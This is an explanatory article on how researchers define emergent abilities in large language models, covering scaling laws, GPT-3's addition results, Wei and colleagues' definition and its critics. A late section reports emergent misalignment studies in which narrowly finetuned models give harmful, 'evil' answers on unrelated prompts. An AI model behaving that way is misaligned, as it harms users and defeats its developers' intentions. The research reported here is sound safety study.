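# Definitions of emergent abilities in large language models

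## What does it mean to scale a language model and measure its abilities?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by training a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numerical settings, on an enormous amount of text. Around 2020 they found that they could improve the result fairly reliably by repeating the same procedure with a bigger network, more text and more computing time. Larger models showed some abilities that nobody had seen in smaller ones, and researchers began to call these abilities emergent. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known definition, under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Other researchers have used the word differently, and some doubt that emergent abilities exist. Much of the disagreement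 depends on how researchers enlarge models and how they test them.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, gives an average of roughly 0.7 words per token. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Repeating this process produces a whole essay, or the answer to a sum, one token at a time.

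Developers also choose how to split numbers into tokens. Meta's Llama 3, for instance, splits them into groups of three digits. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), such choices measurably affect how well a model compares numbers or converts them from one format to another.

The loss measures how well a network predicts text. At each position, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. A network that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 (a common size in this work) would have a loss of 10.8. A model's loss is the average over many positions, and lower is better. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's settings, called parameters, to reduce this average. If a web page contains a worked sum, the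 digits after the equals sign are tokens to predict like any others, so nobody has to label the arithmetic in the training text.

### What counts as scale

Scale refers to the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Because each was trained on 300 billion tokens, comparing them comes close to a controlled experiment on model size.

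Training compute can be estimated from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. To process one token, a network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore estimated compute at 6 operations per parameter per training token. For the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, this gives 6 × 13 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations, which is also the figure Wei and colleagues list. For the 175-billion-parameter version, it gives about 3.15 × 10²³.

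Parameter count, training data and compute do not always increase together. DeepMind used about 5 × 10²³ operations to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated that the same compute would have produced a better model with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher. On a plot against parameters, Chinchilla is far to the left of Gopher, but on a plot against compute, the two have nearly the same horizontal position. Wei and colleagues concluded that no single number fully describes scale. The term "larger model" is therefore incomplete unless the reader knows which quantity it refers to.

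### The scaling law for loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained a large number of networks of the same general design, the Transformer, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded the loss of each. When they plotted loss against scale on axes where each step multiplies by ten, the points fell along a straight line. A straight line on such axes is a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form:

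L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the compute, though C can also be the number of parameters or the amount of data. L∞ is the floor that the loss cannot go below, because no amount of training makes human writing perfectly predictable. A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as C grows. Whenever C grows by a given factor, the part of the loss above L∞ shrinks by a fixed percentage.

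Kaplan and colleagues left the floor out of their fits. For compute, with a well-chosen network size, they found α to be about 0.050, so doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a reduction of a little over 3%. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%. For parameters, with plenty of data available, they found α to be 0.076, so each doubling reduces the loss by about 5%.

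The law is a curve fitted to measurements, and its slope can differ from one regime to another, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local empirical model. Within its range, though, the law has been very dependable. The GPT-3 family extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude in compute, and Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can therefore calculate in advance the resources needed to reach a given loss, which lowers the risk of paying for a very large training run.

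### Testing one ability: three-digit addition

People care more about whether a language model can translate, write a program or add than about its loss. To test these abilities, researchers give it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a fixed rule for scoring the answers.

Brown and colleagues wrote a test of three-digit addition. They generated 2,000 problems by drawing pairs of numbers at random from 0 to 999, and phrased each as a question, such as "What is 556 plus 497?" Before each question they placed 50 other sums with their answers. This is called few-shot prompting. The solved examples are part of the input text, and the model's parameters do not change. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 34.2% of the sums right with no solved examples, 65.5% with one, and 80.4% with 50. A score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a low score may only mean that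 the prompt was poor.

The scoring rule was exact match, so the model earned credit only for producing 1053. Forgetting to carry the 1 from the units column gives 1043, which earned no more than a random word would. Brown and colleagues often found a missing carry when they read through the wrong answers, and they took this as a sign that the model was attempting the computation and not just recalling stored sums. They also searched the training text for the test problems and found 17 of the 2,000, far too few to account for the score.

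Interpreting a score also requires knowing the chance level, the score that random guessing would give. MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, offers four options per question, so guessing earns 25%. Every version of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on it, which shows almost no knowledge, and the full model scored 60%. For three-digit addition, the chance level is almost zero because there are 1,999 possible sums. A random guess would be right about 0.05% of the time, and always answering 999, the most common sum, would be right only 0.1% of the time.

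A scaling curve plots scale on the horizontal axis and benchmark score on the vertical, with one point for each model in a family. The table gives the points for GPT-3. The loss column shows the fitted trend, not measured values, and comes from applying Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 to each model's compute, with the smallest model's loss set to 1.00. The accuracy columns are the few-shot results that Brown and colleagues measured. The table includes TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, for comparison.

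| Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss on the fitted trend | TriviaQA | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 7.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 | 16.3% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.91 | 26.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 0.89 | 32.1% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 0.86 | 42.3% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.82 | 51.6% | 0.90% |
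| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 0.79 | 57.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 0.70 | 71.2% | 80.4% |

From the first row to the sixth, the network grows more than fiftyfold and the loss drops by 18%, but accuracy on addition stays below 1%. In the next row, the network is twice as large, the loss is another 3% lower, and accuracy rises to about 8%. In the last row, the loss is a further 12% lower and accuracy reaches about 80%. Ganguli and colleagues cite rounded versions of these results and compare the plot to a hockey stick.

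Scores on TriviaQA climb with each increase in model size, without such a bend, and Brown and colleagues describe most of their tasks as improving fairly smoothly with size. On addition, the model size at which the bend appears depends on the number of digits. The 13-billion-parameter model got 55.5% of two-digit problems right and the largest model got all of them right, but even the largest got about one in ten five-digit problems right.

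The curve for three-digit addition also has a gap, because Brown and colleagues trained no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Most of the rise happens in that interval, which spans more than a factor of thirteen, so the data cannot show whether accuracy leaps suddenly at, say, 100 billion parameters or climbs steadily throughout. Where the rise begins is also open to interpretation. Wei and colleagues list 13 billion parameters as the size at which the ability emerges. In a Google blog post, *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, Wei and Tay (2022) described the same curve as flat, at about the level of chance, from 100 million to 13 billion parameters. Both descriptions are defensible, depending on whether 8% accuracy counts as being able to add. The 6.7-billion-parameter model was also above chance, with 18 correct answers where blind guessing would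 have produced one.

According to Ganguli and colleagues, the loss can fall smoothly while one ability improves abruptly because the loss is an average over all the training text, and any single task is a tiny part of that text. Performance on one task can change quickly without visibly affecting the average, so it is harder to predict, much as the temperature on a given day is harder to forecast than the average for the season. This shows that the two patterns are compatible, but not why addition improves abruptly when trivia does not, and Ganguli and colleagues say they do not know when or why abrupt changes occur. Part of the explanation may be the scoring rule, since exact match gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right.

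GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its scores now serve as the standard illustration of scaling, not as a guide to what current models can do. The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* concludes that scaling has improved some numerical abilities but left others fragile.

The last column of the table shows that the small models could barely do three-digit addition and that the largest usually could. Researchers can agree on these results and still mean different things when they call the ability emergent. The word has at least five uses in writing about language models, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) found no consensus on which is right.

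## How did Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities in 2022?

In their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues, sixteen researchers at Google, Stanford, the University of North Carolina and DeepMind, call an ability emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Berti and colleagues call this scale-based definition the most used in the academic literature. Wei and colleagues started from a general idea, adapted from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, that emergence occurs when quantitative changes in a system lead to qualitative changes in its behaviour, and made it more specific for language models. They trained no models of their own for the paper, but looked for a common pattern in scaling curves that other groups had published.

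### Three conditions

Wei and colleagues then add two claims. They say that nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extrapolating a scaling law from small models, and that performance on a scaling curve stays near chance up to a critical threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. Together with absence from smaller models, these claims give three conditions, and an ability can meet one without meeting the others.

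GPT-3's scores on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, climbed steadily with model size. Suppose a model has the ability if it answers half the questions correctly. The 2.7-billion-parameter model, at 42.3%, lacks it, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model, at 51.6%, has it. The ability is absent from smaller models and present in larger ones, as the one-sentence definition requires, yet no part of the curve is flat, and extending it would have predicted the result. Wei and colleagues do not want to count such cases. They mention GPT-3's record score on TriviaQA and remark that such abilities are not necessarily emergent, because their scaling curves are smooth and predictable. The other two conditions have to exclude these cases, since the one-sentence definition does not.

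Wei and colleagues use "scaling law" to mean consistent performance improvements, which is looser than the fitted formula for the loss. To extrapolate in this sense, a forecaster takes the small models' scores on the task and extends the line. For three-digit addition, a straight line through the scores of the six smallest GPT-3 models, with size on a logarithmic axis, predicts a score of about 1.5% for the 175-billion-parameter model, which scored 80.4%.

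Extrapolation can also fail on tasks where scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. Jason Wei's 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, calls such a U-shaped curve a great example of emergence. But a falling curve does not fit the 2022 paper's description, "near-random until a certain critical threshold".

The condition about chance does a job that the one-sentence definition leaves undone, because it gives a rule for deciding when a model has an ability. A model near the chance level lacks it and a model well above that level has it. Wei and colleagues put no number on "near" or "well above", however. When they applied the rule to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers, two of them sorted the tasks by hand and kept the label "emergent" for those on which they both felt confident. They acknowledge that the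 result is potentially subjective. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on language models*, gave the shares for 202 of the tasks:

- 33% were emergent.
- 29% improved smoothly.
- 22% were flat, with no model doing better than chance.
- 13% showed no correlation with scale.
- 2.5% got worse with scale.

The paper presents the three conditions as connected. Its abstract gives the one-sentence definition and continues: "Thus, emergent abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models." The abstract on Google's publication page instead defines emergence by close-to-random performance below a sufficiently large scale, and infers unpredictability from that with "hence". The second argument is better, because a line through scores that are all at chance stays at chance and so misses the rise. An ability's absence from smaller models does not by itself make extrapolation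 fail, as TriviaQA shows. Even when the curve is flat, the conclusion covers only one method of forecasting, and a forecaster might have other evidence.

Wei and colleagues also call emergent abilities unpredictable in a different sense, because developers do not explicitly include the tasks in training and so nobody knows the full range of things a model can do. This unpredictability comes from how few tasks people have tried, and it would remain even if every scaling curve were a straight line.

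### Where the thresholds lie

Wei and colleagues listed emergent abilities in a table with the scale at which each appears. That scale is, in effect, the size of the smallest model in a family that scored well above chance. The selection below is in order of training compute. LaMDA and PaLM are Google model families, and FLAN is a version of LaMDA with extra training on instructions. The rows for the scratchpad, instruction following and chain of thought concern techniques, which Wei and colleagues judged by a different rule.

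| Ability or technique | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad for eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Classifying toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Unscrambling words | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Instruction following | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
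| Chain of thought for math word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling word senses apart (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These figures are imprecise. DeepMind's Gopher results cover four model sizes, and the largest two have 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. The TruthfulQA entry therefore means that the ability appeared somewhere within that fortyfold range. Each figure is an upper limit on the true threshold, and how close it is depends on which model sizes researchers trained.

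The threshold for a given task also differs between model families. On a BIG-Bench arithmetic test, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion, with more than five times the compute. On MMLU, an exam benchmark, the table lists thresholds of 175 billion parameters for GPT-3, 280 billion for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla, though the Gopher and Chinchilla entries each cover about half of the subjects.

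TruthfulQA's creators chose questions that GPT-3 models tend to get wrong, and no size of GPT-3 beat chance on it. The largest Gopher model beat chance by more than 20 percentage points, which is why the task is in the table. But when Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-Bench tasks, they put TruthfulQA among those where models beat chance and their performance is unrelated to scale. An ability can therefore count as emergent for one model family or version of a test but not for another.

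### Techniques that help only large models

Wei and colleagues extended the definition from tasks to techniques, meaning ways of prompting a model or training it further (finetuning). A technique counts as an emergent ability if it improves performance only in large enough models, and has no effect or does harm in smaller ones. The comparison is with the same model without the technique, not with chance. A model that scores far above chance still lacks the ability if the technique doesn't improve its score.

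Chain-of-thought prompting is the best-known example. The solved examples in the prompt include intermediate steps, and the model writes out its own steps before answering. On GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, this did no better than ordinary few-shot prompting until models reached about 10²³ FLOPs. Wei and colleagues describe this in their text as roughly 100 billion parameters, but their table lists the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), which Wei wrote with Rishi Bommasani, puts the threshold ten times lower, at 10²² FLOPs. All three figures refer to the same finding, so they are best read as rough. Above the threshold the gain was large. Wei and Tay reported that models at around 10²⁴ FLOPs solved 57% of the problems with the technique. Wei's intuition was that small models cannot keep up an extended chain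 of reasoning, so the attempt only confuses them.

In instruction tuning, developers finetune a model on many tasks, each written as an instruction, so that it can follow instructions for tasks it was not trained on. This lowered performance for LaMDA models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but improved it at 68 billion.

The scratchpad technique also uses finetuning, to make the model write down the intermediate results of a long calculation. It helped models of about 40 million parameters or more with eight-digit addition. Models of about 100 million parameters could also use it on nine-digit sums, which were outside the range of their finetuning examples. This size is also approximate, since an appendix to the paper lists 57 million parameters for the LaMDA model with that training compute.

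The threshold for chain-of-thought prompting is 1,700 or 2,500 times the scratchpad's threshold of 40 million parameters, depending on whether one uses 68 billion or 100 billion for chain-of-thought. A 40-million-parameter model is a third of the size of the smallest GPT-3, which was the "small" end of the addition curve. So "larger" in the definition means only larger than some model that failed, not larger than any particular size.

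Taken literally, this makes the definition easy to satisfy. Wei admitted that most tasks meet it "in an uninteresting way", because a model with one or two parameters would perform at random on nearly anything. The researcher Tal Linzen suggested to him that a definition could include a minimum size, so that an ability would have to be missing from some models with at least that many parameters. Wei agreed that this could be good, but he thought few people would raise the objection and did not specify a size.

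### The paper's qualifications

Wei and colleagues plotted performance against training compute, then repeated the plots with the number of parameters. The two sets of curves had similar shapes because most model families had increased compute roughly in proportion to parameters. The paper has no plots against the amount of training data, since many families used the same number of training tokens at every size. Wei and colleagues also tried perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is not a measure of scale. They computed it on WikiText103, a body of Wikipedia text, for the Gopher and Chinchilla models. MMLU scores plotted against perplexity looked much like those plotted against compute.

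They did not expect the resemblance to last. A model that looks things up in an external store of text, for instance, might reach a low perplexity with little compute. Perplexity is also awkward to compare between model families trained on different data. Wei and colleagues concluded that emergent abilities should probably be "viewed as a function of many correlated variables".

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, took up the idea of using loss as the axis. They held the training text, tokenization and architecture fixed and varied the model size and the amount of data. Models with the same loss performed the same on various tasks, whatever their size. If that holds generally, size matters to an ability only because it lowers the loss, and "absent in smaller models" is a stand-in for "absent in models with a higher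 loss". The finding covers only models with the same training text, tokenization and architecture, so it does not give a common loss threshold for GPT-3 and PaLM.

Wei and colleagues also wrote that the scale at which an ability appears "is not an immutable property of the ability". Better training data, a different architecture or an improved procedure could lower it, and they knew of 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a smaller PaLM model had succeeded where larger models from other families had not. For example, soon after the instruction-tuning result at 68 billion parameters, another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then combined finetuning with feedback from human raters, who preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of much larger ones. Wei and colleagues also allowed that some abilities may never appear,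 and that others may appear but level off well short of a useful standard.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether small models were really making no progress. They took six BIG-Bench tasks that they considered emergent in LaMDA. Three require the model to write the answer (modified arithmetic, transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, and word unscrambling), and the other three are multiple choice. For each task they compared the usual score with the cross-entropy loss, which is the same quantity as the training loss but measured on the correct answer. If the loss fell where the score was flat, the small models were improving in a way that the score did not show.

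The loss fell on all six tasks. Models trained with up to about 10²² FLOPs scored near chance but gave steadily higher probabilities to the right answers. Wei and colleagues still called the abilities emergent. They pointed out that the falling loss did not explain why the scores later rose or let them calculate the scale at which this would happen.

On multiple-choice tasks, the falling loss is also weaker evidence of ability than it first appears. The average log-probability improved for both the right and wrong options, which Wei and colleagues attribute to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. Suppose a model picks one of two options at random and gives it 99%. Its loss is 0.01 half the time and 4.61 the other half, for an average of 2.31. A second model that gives each option 50% always has a loss of 0.69. Its loss is much lower, but it knows no more about the answer, and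 both models have an accuracy of 50%. The log-probabilities of right and wrong options separated only at a certain scale, and accuracy rose at that point. On these tasks, at least some of the earlier drop in loss therefore came from less confident guessing.

Wei and colleagues also scored three tasks with written answers using rules that give partial credit, and performance still jumped. They accepted that requiring a long answer to match exactly can make gradual improvement look sudden, but concluded that this could not fully explain the jumps, partly because multiple-choice tasks show them too.

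The definition does not specify which measurement decides whether an ability is present. On the three written tasks, the small models' loss had started to improve, but Wei and colleagues judged by the scores, which showed no ability.

### Wei's later restatements

Three Stanford researchers disputed this choice of scoring. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that they called emergence a "mirage" because the jump in addition scores became a gradual rise when models got credit for each correct digit. Wei defended the original scoring, arguing that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that giving 37 more credit than −2.591 for being closer would be arbitrary and would not help anyone who needs the sum. He granted that a smooth substitute measure would be very significant if it let researchers predict the score people care about, but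 said he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

Wei conceded more on suddenness. Critics had argued that the jumps appear because researchers train so few model sizes, and that nobody expects one extra parameter to raise accuracy from 50% to 90%. Wei called this reasonable in theory. He replied that even if the curve were smooth at a finer scale, performance would be flat below some size and rise above it, so extrapolating from the flat part would still miss the rise. On this account, an ability can be emergent without appearing suddenly. Wei was struck by the contrast with loss. Developers had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviours could not be predicted even from models with half the compute.

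The role of unpredictability in the definition also changed. The 2022 abstract uses "thus" to present it as a consequence of the definition. The 2023 post gives it as one of four reasons why emergent abilities are notable, alongside the facts that nobody explicitly trains for them, that nobody has tested every task, and that further scaling should bring more. Wei lists it among three "implications" of emergence in *Some intuitions about large language models*. The definition itself now requires only that an ability be absent from smaller models and present in larger ones. On that reading, finding a way to forecast an ability would refute an implication, but the ability would still be emergent.

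The shorter definition is easy to apply widely. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, seven tasks from other papers and 12 techniques. The total depends on how finely one divides the abilities. Wei counted high school physics and college physics as two abilities, but could have counted the average over all of MMLU as one.

By 2024, when he was at OpenAI, Wei was describing emergence mainly as a difference in timing. His lecture slides *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, from after the release of OpenAI's o1 model, treat a model's overall accuracy as a weighted sum over tasks, much as Ganguli and colleagues had treated the loss as an average. Easy tasks such as grammar improve early and hard ones such as mathematics improve late, and Wei calls the late rise "emergent abilities". In his example, models are asked to translate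 a sentence from English into Spanish. Two smaller models, ada and babbage, repeat the English, and the next largest, curie, translates it.

Others, by contrast, have added suddenness to the definition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Wei and colleagues for capabilities that are missing in smaller models and "appear suddenly" once size or compute crosses a threshold, although their one-sentence definition from 2022 does not mention suddenness.

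## What else do researchers mean by "emergent"?

Wei's definitions, early and late, all involve comparing models of different sizes. Other researchers use "emergent" without comparing sizes. Some mean that nobody trained the model to do something, some that the model learned it from its training data, and some that training on one narrow task changed the model's behaviour elsewhere.

### Abilities nobody trained for

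In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani and colleagues (2021) use in-context learning as their example of emergence. This is the ability to take on a new task because the prompt describes it or shows a few solved examples. GPT-3 could do this, and they call the ability "an emergent property that was neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". They write that such emergence "results from scale".

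Other researchers call an ability emergent when a model has it without being trained for it. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, describes in-context learning as a "novel emergent behavior" in which a model answers queries "without being trained on such queries". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found the same usage in studies of numerical understanding, analogical reasoning, legal reasoning and "world models", meaning internal representations of the situation a text describes.

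The phrase "trained for" is ambiguous. If it refers to the goal that developers set, GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token, so everything else it could do was emergent, including spelling. The phrase can also refer to what the training text contained, in which case whether an ability is emergent depends on the text. Nobody set GPT-3 the goal of adding three-digit numbers, but 17 of Brown and colleagues' test sums turned up in its training text, and each one gave the network a little practice at addition.

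### Induced, not constructed

Bommasani and colleagues also give a broader definition, in which a system's behaviour is emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". This covers a network's internal workings as well as its abilities. In older computer vision systems, experts wrote the rules for turning raw pixels into useful features. Deep networks take in the pixels directly, and higher-level features that nobody specified "would emerge through training", as Bommasani and colleagues put it. Researchers use the word in the same way for the board representation they found inside a network trained only to predict moves in the game Othello.

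An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology distinguishes this general sense from the newer one that became common with language models. Engineers can explain a car by its parts because people designed each part to do a job, but developers of a neural network design only its basic structure and training algorithm. Training then sets billions of parameters that begin as random numbers, and whatever the network can do afterwards is emergent in the general sense. The explainer therefore calls emergence "the rule, not the exception, in deep learning." In the newer sense, only abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models scale up count as emergent.

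The general sense of "emergent" describes how a model acquired an ability, and it does not distinguish one ability from another. In this sense, GPT-3's steady improvement on trivia is as emergent as its success at addition, which appears only in larger versions. The 125-million-parameter version has emergent abilities too.

Krakauer and colleagues find the word "emergent" hard to apply to engineered systems, which people rarely describe that way because designers or training aimed at the result. Quartz, by contrast, produces electricity under pressure because of how its atoms interact, and nobody designed or selected it to do so. Language models are hard to classify because nobody designed the way a model translates, but its developers did train it to reproduce text that included translations.

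### Four definitions, one of them untestable

The most careful sorting of these uses is by Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They found at least four definitions in current research:

1. "A property that a model exhibits despite not being explicitly trained for it." They cite Bommasani and colleagues on GPT-3.
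2. "A property that the model learned from the pre-training data." Their example is a 2023 paper by Deshpande and colleagues, which discusses emergence as evidence of "the advantages of pre-training".
3. Wei and colleagues' scale-based definition.
4. The scale-based definition with sharpness and unpredictability added, in the wording of the Stanford researchers who called emergence a mirage.

Rogers and Luccioni say that defining emergent properties as those a model learns from data is the opposite of defining them as those it was not trained to have. They think "learned properties" would be a better name for the first kind, since successful training is supposed to make a model learn from data.

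They also connect learning from data to the scale-based definition. If the training text includes material much like the test questions, a larger network has more capacity to learn that material, so it will score higher than a smaller one trained on the same text. An ability could then meet the scale-based definition only because the test had leaked into the training data.

The definition of emergent properties as those a model was not trained for has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a property can be emergent even if the training data taught it directly, "as long as the developers were unaware of it". Rogers and Luccioni reply that this makes training a language model "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". For example, ChatGPT could produce plausible-looking chess moves, though many were illegal. Its ability to do so is unsurprising given how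 many chess transcripts are online.

On the strong reading, a property is emergent only if the model was "not exposed to training data for that property". To show this, a researcher would have to rule out any basis in the training text for the model's answers. Outsiders cannot do that for ChatGPT, because OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. Rogers and Luccioni argue that the problem remains even when developers publish the data, since nobody has a method for tracing an output to the amount and kinds of evidence in the text. They conclude that no evidence exists for emergent properties in this sense, and call such properties a hypothesis, "if not wishful thinking".

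Rogers and Luccioni do not think that writing new test questions is enough to rule out overlap with the training data, because a new question may closely resemble an old one. They cite a finding that about 30% of the test questions in three popular question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets, which are tiny compared with the text used to train a language model. Some training text may also never have been public. Until spring 2023, OpenAI could by default train on what researchers submitted through its programming interface, including their trickiest test cases. Rogers and Luccioni also point to a study by Bubeck and colleagues, who wrote new test cases, checked them against public web data, and concluded that GPT-4 had a very advanced theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. At least two later studies came to the opposite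 conclusion.

Barrie and Tornberg (2025) make a similar argument about a specific case in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*. Ashery and colleagues had paired language models to play a naming game, in which players try to settle on the same name for something, and reported that the models spontaneously developed conventions like those in human societies. Barrie and Tornberg argue that the models were reproducing conventions from their pre-training data, and that they recognised the structure of the game despite Ashery and colleagues' precautions. If a model would behave the same way whether it invented a convention or remembered one, the two explanations are "observationally equivalent", and its behaviour cannot show which is correct.

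Rogers and Luccioni are right about the burden of proof, at least for claims about particular models. But perhaps no ability could meet the standard of the strong reading, since a network has to learn from something. Three-digit addition doesn't meet it, because the training text contained sums. Yet too few of the test sums were found there to explain GPT-3's score, so the model had evidently generalised well beyond the sums it had seen, or at least beyond exact copies of them. How far an ability extends past the training examples is a question of degree, and researchers can study it without showing that the training data contained nothing relevant.

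Even in-context learning, the original example, may depend on the data. Rogers and Luccioni cite work by Chan and colleagues suggesting that it appears only in Transformers trained on sequences with a structure similar to those used to test it. In-context learning would then have a basis in the training text, even if developers did not aim for it.

### Emergent abilities as in-context learning

Berti and colleagues list "Emergent abilities are in-context learning" among the definitions they collect. They attribute it to a "tacit consensus in the media" and cite no publication. They say that people use "emergent" for every capability a model develops implicitly while learning to predict the next token, and that researchers test these capabilities with few-shot prompting.

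This goes further than Bommasani and colleagues, for whom in-context learning is one emergent property. It also classifies some abilities differently from Wei and colleagues. The smallest GPT-3's 7% on TriviaQA would count as emergent because it came from pre-training and a few-shot prompt, even though no scaling threshold was involved. Instruction following in FLAN is in Wei and colleagues' table but would not count, because Google produced it with further training. In 2023, Lu and colleagues tested the separate claim that the jumps in Wei and colleagues' curves occur because larger models are better at in-context learning.

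### Emergent misalignment

Since 2025, many AI safety researchers have used "emergent" for a side effect of finetuning. Betley and colleagues finetuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, because researchers call behaviour misaligned when it conflicts with what the developers intended, as harmful advice does. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. Other groups have since produced it by finetuning on bad medical advice and on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

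In emergent misalignment, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), narrow finetuning causes misaligned behaviour on prompts "far beyond the scope of the training data". This differs from the better-known problem of finetuning that weakens a model's refusals, so that it complies with harmful requests it would previously have declined. The paper describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and scales. The scale-based definition requires an ability to be missing from smaller models, so "emergent" must mean something else here. It seems to mean that the behaviour was broad and unexpected.

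If so, the label depends on what researchers can foresee, and Li and colleagues tested whether they could predict harmful answers before finetuning. They used 12 combinations of six models and four harmful finetuning datasets, and collected 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before finetuning, they measured how far the model's internal response to each prompt was from its average response to the training prompts. After finetuning, another model graded how "evil" each answer was from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. The Spearman correlation between distance and score, which compares the two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models without the harmful finetuning.

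The figure probably overstates the relationship for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the grades over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer that gave the best correlation. The result also concerns which prompts will be worst affected, and does not by itself predict how much misalignment a dataset will cause. That depends heavily on the format of the data. Rewriting datasets from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content the same reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

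Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before finetuning could predict its scores on particular questions afterwards. They describe the misalignment as "broad (yet uneven)". If such forecasts improve, the reason for calling the behaviour emergent will no longer apply, though the behaviour will be just as harmful.

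### How common the confusion is

Krakauer and colleagues say that Berti and colleagues surveyed around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with abilities appearing discontinuously as data or model size increases. The sample favours this meaning, so the survey may overstate how dominant it is. For their main section on emergent abilities, Berti and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "Emergent Abilities", a phrase that Wei and colleagues made popular, together with "Large Language model". The search could easily have missed papers on emergent misalignment or emergent world models.

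The largest review, de Wynter's *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (2025), assessed over 2,000 works from 2020 to 2024 against standards such as the use of statistical tests. It describes claims of emergent behaviour as a centre of controversy. The abstract of the August 2024 draft reported a decline in such claims, but the published abstract does not mention it, so the decline is weak evidence that researchers are abandoning the word. Even a reliable count of these claims would not show what researchers meant by "emergent".

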